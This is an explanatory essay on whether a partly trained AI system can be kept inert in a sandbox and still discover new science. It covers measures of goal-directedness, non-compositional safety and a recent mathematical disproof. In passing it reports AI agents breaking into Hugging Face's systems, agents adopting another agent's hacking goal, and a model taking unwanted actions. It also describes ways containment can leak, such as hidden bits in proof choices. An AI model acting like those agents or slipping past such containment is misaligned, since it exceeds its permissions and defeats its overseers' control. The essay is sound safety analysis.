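# Can a partly trained AI system be safely contained and still make scientific discoveries?

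## The question and where it comes from

In AI safety research, containment means limiting from outside what an AI system can reach, know or send out. Under some plans for very capable AI, developers would use containment to keep the system harmless during training, then put it to work on real problems once training had made it trustworthy. They also expect the system to come to understand things that no human understands, which is their reason for building it. In 2022 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people would want), argued that these two expectations may be incompatible.

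Suppose a laboratory wants a cure for a disease nobody can treat. Its staff reason that a system able to design a new drug could also do a lot of damage, so they train it in a sandbox, a computing environment with no access to anything outside. They test and correct the system until they are satisfied that it will behave well, then ask it for the cure. But the cure depends on a mechanism in the disease that no biologist has described, which raises the question of when the system learns about it.

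If the system learns about the disease in the sandbox, then it has done original biology before anyone trusts it, and for a while it has understood the disease better than the people guarding it. If it learns afterwards, while working on the cure, then the staff tested and approved a system that knew less than the one that will design the drug.

### Training, use and the time in between

Most leading AI systems today are built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, starting with pre-training. In this stage, a program runs through an enormous quantity of text, has the network predict what comes next at each point, and adjusts the weights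 slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the result as a model that can predict the most likely next word and has picked up the patterns of language and basic facts about the world. A model trained only to predict in this way is called a base model.

Post-training comes next. Developers train the base model further on examples they have chosen, and they apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The reward may come from people's judgements of the model's answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Reinforcement learning makes the model better at hard problems, and it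 is also one of the main ways developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests and keep within limits.

Use, also called inference, begins when somebody gives the trained model a task. The parameters normally stay fixed during use, but the system can still write out long chains of reasoning, run programs, search the web and keep notes, so it may well finish a task with information it lacked at the start. Training and use also overlap, because developers often keep adjusting a model after its release based on how people use it.

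A partly trained system is one whose training is unfinished, including the training meant to make it safe. The laboratory wants its partly trained system to be inert, meaning that it has no significant effect on the world beyond the outputs its makers intend. It has good reason to want this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call AI training "far from perfect" and accept that any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Training can even make a system's behaviour worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour that led two of its models to break into another company's systems.

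The question matters because AI systems do not reliably become safe before they become capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and also took unwanted actions while staff were using it. The company then paused access and trained the model further. Developers have begun to add safeguards for the period when a model is capable but not yet safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, monitoring of everything the model does with tools, and a set of alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. The scenario of a laboratory with a sandbox is therefore only a slight simplification of current practice.

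### The inventor's wheel

*Shell games* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) approaches the problem through the history of failed machines. The title refers to the street swindle in which the ball is never under the shell the onlooker picks. His main comparison is with Bhāskara's wheel, a medieval design for a wheel that would turn forever without fuel. Weights hang from movable bars around the rim, which stretch outwards on the descending side and fold in on the rising side. Because a weight further from the axle exerts more turning force (torque), the descending side should always exert more torque than the rising side and keep the wheel turning.

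He imagines someone asking the inventor what lifts the weights on the way up. The inventor answers that the weights coming down on the other side do, because they sit further out and so pull harder, and that the wheel's momentum flips them over into that position. The questioner objects that flipping a weight up takes energy, which comes out of the wheel's own motion. The inventor concedes this at once and changes the design so that the weights slide sideways, which takes almost no energy. The questioner replies that the weights will fall back again unless something holds them, so the inventor adds something to hold them. But the weights must then come in again before the climb, and pushing them inwards at the bottom means lifting them. The inventor adds a ramp to do the lifting, but the ramp pushes back on the wheel.

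Every reply sounds reasonable while one is looking at the part it concerns. The missing work has simply moved to a part nobody is looking at. In this case a sceptic can skip the cross-examination altogether, because physics settles the total in advance. The work gravity does on a weight of mass *m* depends only on the heights at which the weight starts and ends:

*W* = *mg*(*h*<sub>start</sub> − *h*<sub>end</sub>)

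Each weight returns to its starting height after a full turn, so *W* = 0 for each one whatever path it took, and friction stops the wheel.

Benson-Tilsen suspects that some plans for safe AI work like the inventor's wheel. He has in mind plans for AGI, an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level, which is supposed to transform the world for the better without killing everyone. He puts five questions to any such plan, here in paraphrase:

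- What work beyond human ability will the system do, and which parts of it do that work, and when?
- How does it become able to do the work, and at what points does it understand something it did not understand before?
- By what process does it come to have large effects on the world?
- What settles the direction of those effects, and where did that come from?
- Where do human operators have to make judgements, and how much hangs on their judging well?

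If the answers keep changing, the plan may obscure its hardest step. He develops two cases of this. In the first, a designer argues that the whole system is safe because every part is weak. The second concerns new understanding and leads to the dilemma below.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) independently makes a very similar comparison in *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay he mostly drafted in 2021, and explains its logic. His example is a man who claimed to have designed a spaceship drive that pushes forwards without throwing anything backwards, and who offered a spreadsheet as proof. Yudkowsky replies that every known physical interaction conserves momentum, so every term in the spreadsheet should have been zero, and any other total had to be a bookkeeping error. An inventor with a working drive would start with the one term that isn't zero. Yudkowsky likewise asks anyone with a plan for aligning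 a superhuman AI to name the step that overcomes the central difficulty before describing the rest of the plan.

He also concedes that the demand can be unfair. A prosecutor in a trial over the teaching of evolution might insist on hearing when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey, then dismiss the true answer, a long sum of small changes, as evasion. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further and argued that only someone who can name the conserved quantity is entitled to ask which step violates it. That objection applies here, because energy has a conservation law and Benson-Tilsen offers none for understanding. Understanding plainly can grow, or there would be no science. To amount to a proof, the comparison would need a reason why understanding cannot grow inside something harmless, and the wheel doesn't provide one. Benson-Tilsen more or less grants this. He writes that a sound plan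 might have no fixed answers to his questions, just as a building can stand although different beams carry the load depending on where people put the furniture. The comparison is a method of questioning, and the argument about understanding needs its own support.

### The dilemma

That argument begins from the task, because a system that is to do very new things in very new circumstances must come to understand a great deal that is new to it. If the laboratory's staff say their system will be safe because they have trained it to use its understanding as people would wish, Benson-Tilsen answers that they have not explained where the understanding came from. He then considers in turn the two times when the system could have gained it.

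If the system gains new understanding while in use, the staff rely on two things that its training did not directly establish. The system must be able to gain that understanding without much change in whatever ultimately steers its actions, and it must use the understanding to produce the effects they want. Training a system to make good use of what it already understands achieves less than this. For example, the laboratory may have used thousands of examples to teach its system never to recommend a treatment that harms patients, but all of them involved treatments and harms that somebody could describe at the time. If the system then discovers a kind of intervention that fits none of those descriptions, the staff need some reason to think that the lesson still applies and that the discovery has not changed the system's aims.

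Suppose instead that the system gains its understanding of the disease during training. The staff then have to explain how training produced it. They could not have supplied that understanding, since they do not have it themselves, and the training procedure has no access to the details of the situations in which the finished system will later work. So something in the sandbox must have gone beyond the material the staff supplied. If the partly trained system did this, by forming hypotheses about the disease and improving its own methods of testing them, then the discovery came from the same kind of activity that made the staff want a sandbox.

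Benson-Tilsen sees one possible solution. A training or search program might find the crucial understanding and deliver it in a form that is itself inert, or already aligned with what people want. People would have to be able to see that the program was safe, and it would have to run a known algorithm, not be an agent (a system that, across many situations, chooses its actions for the future they bring about), and not improve itself. He contrasts this with a budding AGI "doing its own science". He calls it an open question whether such a program can exist, and says that finding one would be a large advance. Without an insight of that kind, he says, the training algorithm and the partly trained system together "may be an impossible combination of safely inert, and able to find new understanding".

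In that sentence, Benson-Tilsen says only that this "may" be impossible without an insight he does not rule out. He also limits this suspicion to the side of the dilemma where understanding comes in training. If the system instead learns new things in use, its developers must show that its aims hold steady, which he does not call impossible. He does not consider at any length a laboratory that keeps its finished system in the sandbox while the system looks for the cure, and lets out only the answer. Somebody would then have to judge whether the answer is safe to act on, which is the last of his five questions. He also leaves open whether training and use are the right way to divide the life of a mind. If a system learns a little in each, over many rounds, its developers would have to address the problems of both.

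### Three answers

One response is that containing a partly trained AI system safely while it makes scientific discoveries is impossible, or so nearly impossible that nobody should rely on it. Benson-Tilsen later wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that designing an AGI that does what humans want is so hard that raising human intelligence is a better investment, and that stopping research on AGI capabilities matters more than working on the design problem. Yudkowsky is also skeptical of proposals to build more capable AI systems first and then have them solve alignment, because no published proposal shows how to check that their answers are honest or correct. Both men are judging the prospects for aligning advanced AI in general, however, and a person could share their pessimism and still believe that a contained system might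 discover a drug. To defend impossibility in the narrower case, someone would have to show that discovery itself requires something that containment must exclude, such as the pursuit of goals.

A more hopeful response is that the right design would combine safe containment with scientific discovery. Benson-Tilsen left this possibility open, and his conditions roughly specify such a design. Its defenders must produce the design, or at least say which step generates the new understanding and why that step is harmless. A program that searches a space of possible molecules by a fixed, published rule would easily satisfy most of his conditions. Whether it would ever find the kind of understanding he means, rather than just another molecule, depends on what counts as understanding.

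Others would say that inertness is unnecessary. They would have the laboratory work on the system's motives, with people watching and able to step in, instead of trying to make it incapable of affecting the world. Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and they ask it, for the present period, to put not undermining human oversight above even its other ethical commitments, because its training may have gone wrong. *Giving AIs safe motivations* also seeks safety through an AI's motives. It proposes making sure that the AI follows instructions where failure would do no great harm, preventing it from merely faking good behaviour there, and then extending the result to dangerous situations. OpenAI concludes from its experience with the model that did the geometry that no fixed set of tests will anticipate everything, so a developer should release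 a system to a few users under close watch, pause when something goes wrong, and use what it has learned to train the system again. This approach gives up the guarantee that an inert system would have offered, since some mistakes will happen outside the sandbox. It also has to deal with the first half of the dilemma, because a system that learns new things while it works among people is safe only if its aims stay intact as it learns.

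## What it means for an AI system to be inert

Benson-Tilsen's dilemma depends on what "inert" means. A partly trained system might have no unintended effects because it has no access to the world (isolation), because it has access but lacks the ability or knowledge to change much (weakness), or because it has both access and ability but isn't trying to bring anything about (aimlessness).

### Isolation, weakness and aimlessness

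A system can be isolated, weak or aimless without being the other two. A skilled hacking program that searches for ways to copy itself, running in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, is isolated but neither weak nor aimless. A chess program on a public server is weak in the relevant sense, however well it plays, because it has learned only about chess. It isn't isolated, and it isn't aimless, since it picks its moves in order to win. A network that predicts how poisonous a chemical is, and that anyone can use through a web browser, is aimless. It isn't isolated, and it isn't weak, since it has plenty of dangerous knowledge.

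Learning undermines these conditions in different ways. The loss of weakness is the most predictable, because the laboratory wants its system to understand a disease better than any biologist does, and a system that manages this is no longer weak in that area. Isolation can fail suddenly, even after a sandbox has held for months, because the system may learn of a gap that the builders missed. Aimlessness has no fixed connection with how much a system knows. It can end because training rewarded results, or because a person or another AI system supplied a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had set.

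Isolation and weakness can be measured without reference to an agent's goals, using a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's action carries about a later state of its surroundings, given the present state. It is near zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference, and high if different actions reliably lead to different futures. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated it from records of what language model agents saw and did. In one test, they put an agent in the corner of a grid of 25 squares. When immovable boxes shut it in, it could only move between two squares, and its empowerment was very low. Its empowerment was higher when there was an open route between the boxes, and highest when the boxes shut it in but it could push them.

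An agent that had not yet discovered pushing would presumably have scored about as low as the one behind immovable boxes. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the containment is strong or the agent just hasn't learned what it can do. Song and colleagues also score only the actions an agent actually takes, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero, whatever else it could have done. A laboratory would need the older definition of empowerment, which takes the maximum over every way the agent might act.

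### Outcomes and rules of conduct

Aimlessness is harder to pin down, since it requires a definition of the aims that are missing. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, offer one as part of an argument that hard science requires outcome-directed behaviour. Their idea is that a goal is outcome-directed if success depends only on how things turn out, and not on how they got there:

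MI(actions; goal | later states) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured here in bits. The bar means "for someone who already knows", "Goal" is a variable that records success or failure, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows the later states, learning the earlier actions should barely reduce their uncertainty about whether the system succeeded. For a rule of conduct, Barnett and Gillen reverse the formula, so that once the observer knows the actions and the early states, learning the later states should barely reduce their uncertainty about whether the system kept the rule.

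Suppose a laboratory robot has to put a vial in a freezer by noon. It takes the corridor half the time and goes through the ward the other half, and it succeeds on eight days out of ten by either route. The later state records only whether the vial is in the freezer at noon. We can compare the goal "the vial is in the freezer at noon" with the rule "stay out of the ward".

An observer who looks in the freezer knows whether the robot achieved the goal, and learning the route adds nothing to that. Looking in the freezer gives no evidence about whether the robot kept the rule, because both routes work equally often. The odds that it did are still even, so learning the route provides exactly one bit of information. An observer who knows only the route knows whether the robot kept the rule, but still has −0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 − 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the vial.

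| | What the route adds for someone who knows the later state | What the later state adds for someone who knows the route |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: vial in the freezer at noon | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Rule: stay out of the ward | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The result depends on what counts as the later state. If that state included the ward door's log, the observer could learn the route from it, and the rule would count as an outcome-directed goal. Barnett and Gillen therefore prefer to include only facts relevant to the goal. A goal that succeeds whatever anyone does also counts as outcome-directed, but only trivially, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

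The formula also classifies goals rather than systems. A robot that wandered at random would sometimes put the vial in the freezer too. To call a system outcome-directed, we have to show that it chooses its actions to bring about the outcome. Barnett and Gillen look for this in how the system handles obstacles nobody prepared it for. They treat it as a matter of degree, since a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked flat. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a more precise test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions came to affect the world differently. In the freezer example, the test is whether the robot would go to the new location if the staff moved the freezer and told it.

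### Measuring goal-directedness in trained networks

Most attempts to measure goal-directedness start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may credit a system with a goal when that helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on this idea. The tester picks an outcome and imagines a set of agents that pursue it with every degree of competence but otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the system's behaviour than blind guessing does.

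In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that best fits the mouse's behaviour also goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, and it predicts the mouse with an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the most possible for a single two-way choice. Another proposal from that year, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), compares how likely a system's behaviour is under a more goal-directed way of generating it and under a less goal-directed one.

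MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure only in a small grid, and they warn that it may be infeasible to compute for large problems. The score also depends on which outcome the tester chooses, and it may be misleadingly low if the system is aiming at something the tester has not thought of. Scoring a language model on the text it writes is not very informative, because any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly directed towards producing its own outputs.

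A mouse that misses the cheese may also be trying hard and have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have done by using all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a slightly inaccurate measuring tool that can be used repeatedly. They first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's 18 and the model's own 17, the model would score two thirds, because it gained 2 centimetres over random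 towers and the simulated builder gained 3. Most of the models they tested, from spring 2025 and earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models typically measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

This separates "cannot" from "does not try", but only for the goal in the instructions. A partly trained system with a different goal might score as low as a system with no goal at all. Later researchers have therefore looked inside the network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. They trained a probe (a separate small network) to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as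 it works). They then checked whether each move was good on the reconstructed map. On average 82.5 per cent were, and so were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. Many moves that seemed to ignore the goal were therefore sensible given the model's inaccurate map. Others were not, such as picking up a key that opened nothing, which the model did in 17 per cent of runs where the maze contained one.

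Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went on to estimate values as well as beliefs in the same model. They use a probe to work out where the model represents itself as being, and they fit a value to each position so that the moves the model actually made come out as likely as possible. The belief-action gap is then

gap = max<sub>*a*′</sub> E[*V*(*a*′)] − E[*V*(*a*)]

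where *a* is the move the model made, *a*′ ranges over all the moves open to it, *V* is the fitted value of the position a move leads to, and E averages over the places where the model may think it is. A gap of zero means the model did what was best by its own lights. Over 3,194 decisions the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though the probe's picture of its position became less precise. These numbers need some caution. The fitted values predicted only 45.2 per cent of new moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before, where a random guess among four moves gets 25. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a unit of value need not mean the same in both.

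In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, and found that it rose the longer the tested models reasoned or acted. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is only partly reassuring for a laboratory, because an accident is also an unintended effect on the world. Bias also doesn't prove that a model has a goal, since a calculator with a wiring fault makes the same error every time.

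Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and any goal has a slightly more detailed version that fits the same behaviour. On their view, a score only measures how well some formal model fits a system. They seem right that no test will reveal the one true goal, but a laboratory may not need to know it. The laboratory mostly wants to know whether its system is steering anything that matters, such as its own access to the network, and uncertainty about the exact goal does little harm there. However, as MacDermott and colleagues concede, low scores on every outcome the laboratory has thought to check are weak evidence about the outcomes it hasn't.

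### From a rock to a theorem prover

Kenton and colleagues distinguish having an effect from aiming at one. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't aiming to stop the water, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Measures of goal-directedness have more trouble with inert objects. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the stone zero, since they prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards what it cannot affect. The formula of Everitt and colleagues gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

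Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, even though it looks purposeful when it makes up for a cold night or an open window. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. They count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

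A chess engine is outcome-directed by any reasonable standard. Barnett and Gillen point out that winning combines an outcome with a rule, because the final position shows the checkmate but not whether every move was legal. An engine that can only make legal moves has just the outcome left to pursue. It pursues that outcome relentlessly but harms nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. So a system can have aims and still be inert, as long as its knowledge stays that limited.

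How goal-directed a protein-structure predictor is depends on the outcome one picks. This kind of network predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. It can't alter how the protein folds, so its goal-directedness towards the real shape is zero, but its goal-directedness towards the accuracy of its own prediction would be close to the maximum. One can't infer much about the network's effects from either score, because those effects come from chemists who use the predicted shape to design a drug or a poison.

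A base model that continues a story about a clever embezzler will write out the embezzler's plan step by step. The plan does nothing as text in a file. But if the developers have connected the model to a program that carries out whatever it writes, the plan affects the world as a schemer's would, without any further training. This can happen even if base models are aimless, as they would be if Hägele and colleagues are right that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers".

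The last case is a theorem prover whose proofs reach the outside only if they pass a verifier, a program that checks a proof regardless of how it was found. The prover's search may be strongly goal-directed, so its inertness has to come from this restriction on its output. But accepted proofs can still carry other information. If a theorem has a million acceptable proofs, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word, and long proofs leave room for far more. The verifier also checks only that the theorem is true, and a true theorem may be dangerous to release if, for example, it shows how to break a cipher.

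### Parts and wholes

Benson-Tilsen argues that a system made of harmless parts is not necessarily harmless, as some designers claim it is. His example is the brain, which can have large effects on the world although no single neuron can. He argues that any system with large effects must work out how to produce them, in one part or in several working together, and that until someone understands that process, nobody can say what the effects will be aimed at.

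*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a small formal version of this. Suppose one program can read a company's confidential files and another can send email. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. The proof uses only three capabilities and a rule that two of them together produce the third. A map that records only which single capability leads to which other would not show the danger, because the leak requires both programs.

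*Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies similar reasoning to skills, the packaged abilities that people add to AI agents, and treats the order in which an agent uses its capabilities as significant. A skill with two capabilities allows four arrangements: each alone, and the pair in either order. An inspector who separately checks two such skills with no capabilities in common therefore checks eight arrangements. Combining the skills allows 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 arrangements, 56 of which the inspector has not checked. The paper also proves that if the combination is safe then each skill is safe alone, but this holds only because adding a part never removes anything in its model. Locks and filters do remove things, and containment relies on a system being safe as a whole even when it has an unsafe part, which the paper's model does not allow.

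For a partly trained system, it also matters what is counted as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues note that a frozen policy learned by reinforcement learning will generally not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy. On their definition, the training process is an agent and the frozen policy usually isn't. Today's language models blur this distinction, since they can often adapt mid-task when told what has changed. An inspector who tests saved copies of the network one at a time could therefore find no agent in any of them and miss the agent formed by the copies together with the procedure that keeps improving them, which is the combination Benson-Tilsen is suspicious of.

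One way to prove the whole system inert might be to show that, however its parts behave, separately or together, it changes the outside world very little except through its intended output. This limit would cover every combination of parts without anyone having to list them. It would not cover the intended output, such as a cure, which is supposed to change the world.

"Inert" could also mean that the system's outputs are not aimed at any effect. To establish this, one would have to show that the whole system, including its training, would have produced the same outputs even if those outputs had had different effects. Pre-training on a fixed collection of text comes fairly close, because the network's predictions cannot change the text that follows. Reinforcement learning does not, because it adapts behaviour to its results. Even with such a proof, the laboratory would still have to worry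 about unintended harm, as with the chemists and the poison.

The remaining possibility is that "inert" describes a property that is preserved when parts are combined, which would rescue the designers' argument. Energy conservation works this way. A physicist can show that no weight on Bhāskara's wheel, a proposed perpetual motion machine, creates energy, and conclude that the whole wheel doesn't either. Weakness is different, because weak parts can combine into a capable system. Given a complete list of a system's capabilities and the rules by which they combine, one could still work out everything the system can do and check that none of it is forbidden. But when a system discovers that two harmless compounds react to form a third, it adds a rule to that list, and combinations that were previously useless may produce something new. A proof that a learning system is too weak to do harm would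 therefore have to cover rules that haven't been discovered yet.

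## What counts as new understanding

Benson-Tilsen's dilemma applies only to a system that comes to understand something that neither it nor its makers understood before. Producing something new is not enough, because a random number generator soon prints a number nobody has written down, and a program that lists possible molecules will list some that no chemist has made.

### Recalling, combining, exploring and transforming

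The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities allowed by a fixed set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. One of her examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring. Chemists had thought of carbon molecules as open chains, so they could not have found the ring by searching among chains.

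A laboratory's system could respond to an untreatable disease in any of these ways, or with no creativity at all. It might recall a standard treatment from its training data, combine two existing drugs, or search a billion variants of a known molecule for one that works better. Or it might conclude that what everyone had taken for an infection is a fault in how a protein folds, which would open up kinds of treatment nobody had thought to look for.

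Searching a fixed space can still achieve a great deal. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave OpenAI's model open problems from public collections, such as finding the best solution to a scheduling or packing task under fixed constraints. Nine years of work on commercial software had not settled ten of them. A single copy of the model, running for half an hour on average, outperformed all the software that people had designed. The problem file fixed the space of possible answers in advance, but the model wrote its own search methods and proofs for each problem. A system can therefore search a fixed space and still be inventive in how it searches.

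Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), sets a stricter standard in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*. He says that a mind gains understanding when it comes to possess a new idea, meaning that the idea is connected well enough to the rest of the mind for the mind to use it. He adds that ideas tend to be more general than their current use, and that the most important new ones change the way many older ones work. This suggests that a mind understands something only if it can use it outside the context where it found it. A program that finds a good drug by trying every molecule on a list would fail this test, because it has nothing to apply to the next disease. A biologist who discovered the folding fault would pass if she then recognised the same fault in a different illness.

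Because new understanding is general by this test, it also makes a system harder to contain. The system may later use a general idea in ways that nobody considered during testing, whereas the laboratory can roughly predict what it will do with an idea that is useful only for the problem that produced it.

### Four steps of scientific work

The risk also depends on what kind of work leads to the discovery. In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated how much an AI system could do for science before it became dangerous, and a ladder of four steps emerges from their exchange:

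1. proving theorems that a machine can check
2. drawing conclusions from data that others have collected
3. choosing which experiments to do
4. running a long research project.

A theorem prover needs no information about the world. The rules of logic settle whether a proof is correct, and a verifier can apply them without knowing how the system found the proof. Benson-Tilsen similarly points out that when a search has a single checkable answer and the program works perfectly, an observer can ignore everything that went on inside the program.

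Drawing conclusions from data introduces hypotheses about the real world. Many hypotheses may fit the same measurements, so no formal check can show which is true. The system also has to model whatever produced the data, which may include the people who collected it.

A system that chooses experiments also has to plan. Suppose one of eight genes causes a disease, and a biologist can switch off any group of them to see whether the disease disappears. Testing the genes one at a time may take seven experiments, while switching off half of the remaining candidates each time always takes three. To plan this, a system has to predict what each experiment could reveal and consider its own actions as causes of what it will later observe.

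A long project also requires persistence. The system must keep working on a question through months of failed attempts, obtain equipment or computing time, and find another approach when one is blocked. This is close to the definition of outcome-directed behaviour, although Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about how far up the ladder a system can get without such behaviour.

The steps do not always come in this order. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Work on the lowest step can evidently take a lot of persistence too.

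### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, since each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points (OpenAI, 2026).

A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a step of five spaces along a row has length 1, and so does a step of three spaces across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, each point has 12 such steps, which makes about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/√325, each point has 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways: 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². Erdős showed that continuing this way gives *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks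 towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same holds for every arrangement.

To see what the model changed, it helps to treat the grid as a number system. The point three across and four up becomes 3 + 4*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Every such number has a mirror image with the sign of *i* reversed, and dividing a number by its mirror image always gives a step of length 1:

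(2 + *i*) / (2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*) / 5

The numbers 2 + *i* and 2 − *i* are also factors of 5, since (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) = 5. Some other primes, such as 13 and 17, split into mirror pairs too, and each pair gives another choice when building unit steps. Each of these primes provides only one pair, so Erdős had to use larger and larger primes to get more steps. Larger primes require a finer grid, which makes the number of points grow much faster than the number of steps.

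OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Larger number systems contain roots such as √5 in addition to *i*, and in a suitable one a single prime splits into many mirror pairs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) to need only one such prime, for example 101. If the numbers in such a system have 2*f* coordinates, 101 splits into *f* pairs. Each additional pair multiplies the number of combinations, so the number of unit steps grows exponentially with *f*.

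The numbers of the larger system form a regular lattice in a space of 2*f* dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points within a bounded region and projects them onto the plane, rather like a shadow, in such a way that no two land on the same spot and the unit steps still have length 1. The number of points grows exponentially with *f* as well. Ignoring a factor of two, the result is

pairs ≥ *A*<sup>*f*</sup> and points ≤ *B*<sup>*f*</sup>, with *A* > *B*

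so the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log *A* / log *B*. If *A* were 110 and *B* were 100, for example, that power would be about 1.02 however large *f* became. This contradicts Erdős's conjecture, which requires the power to fall towards 1. The remaining task is to find number systems that stay dense enough as *f* increases, and number theorists already had a theory that supplies them. The simplified proof gives a power of only about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked the result, has since raised it to 1.014.

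### How new the idea was

Mathematicians already knew most of the ingredients, but Alon and colleagues name one that was new, which was letting the number system grow without limit. Sawin explains why people had missed this. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid uses one fixed number system, and every system gives the same bound, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase but found the idea daunting because such constructions often fail.

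In Boden's terms, the disproof is combinational, because it applies number theory to a question in geometry. Whether it is also transformational depends on whose conceptual space one considers. For someone working with Erdős's grid, the number system was fixed, and varying it allowed arrangements that the old method could not produce. Number theorists vary number systems all the time, so to them the disproof looks more like exploration. A laboratory therefore cannot use Boden's categories to judge how far its system has gone beyond existing knowledge unless it says whose knowledge it means.

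Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, suggests a measure that makes this comparison explicit. He asks how long a hint experts would need in order to reconstruct the proof. An expert could also do without a hint of *k* binary digits by trying all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible hints, so a rough measure of difficulty is

2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*

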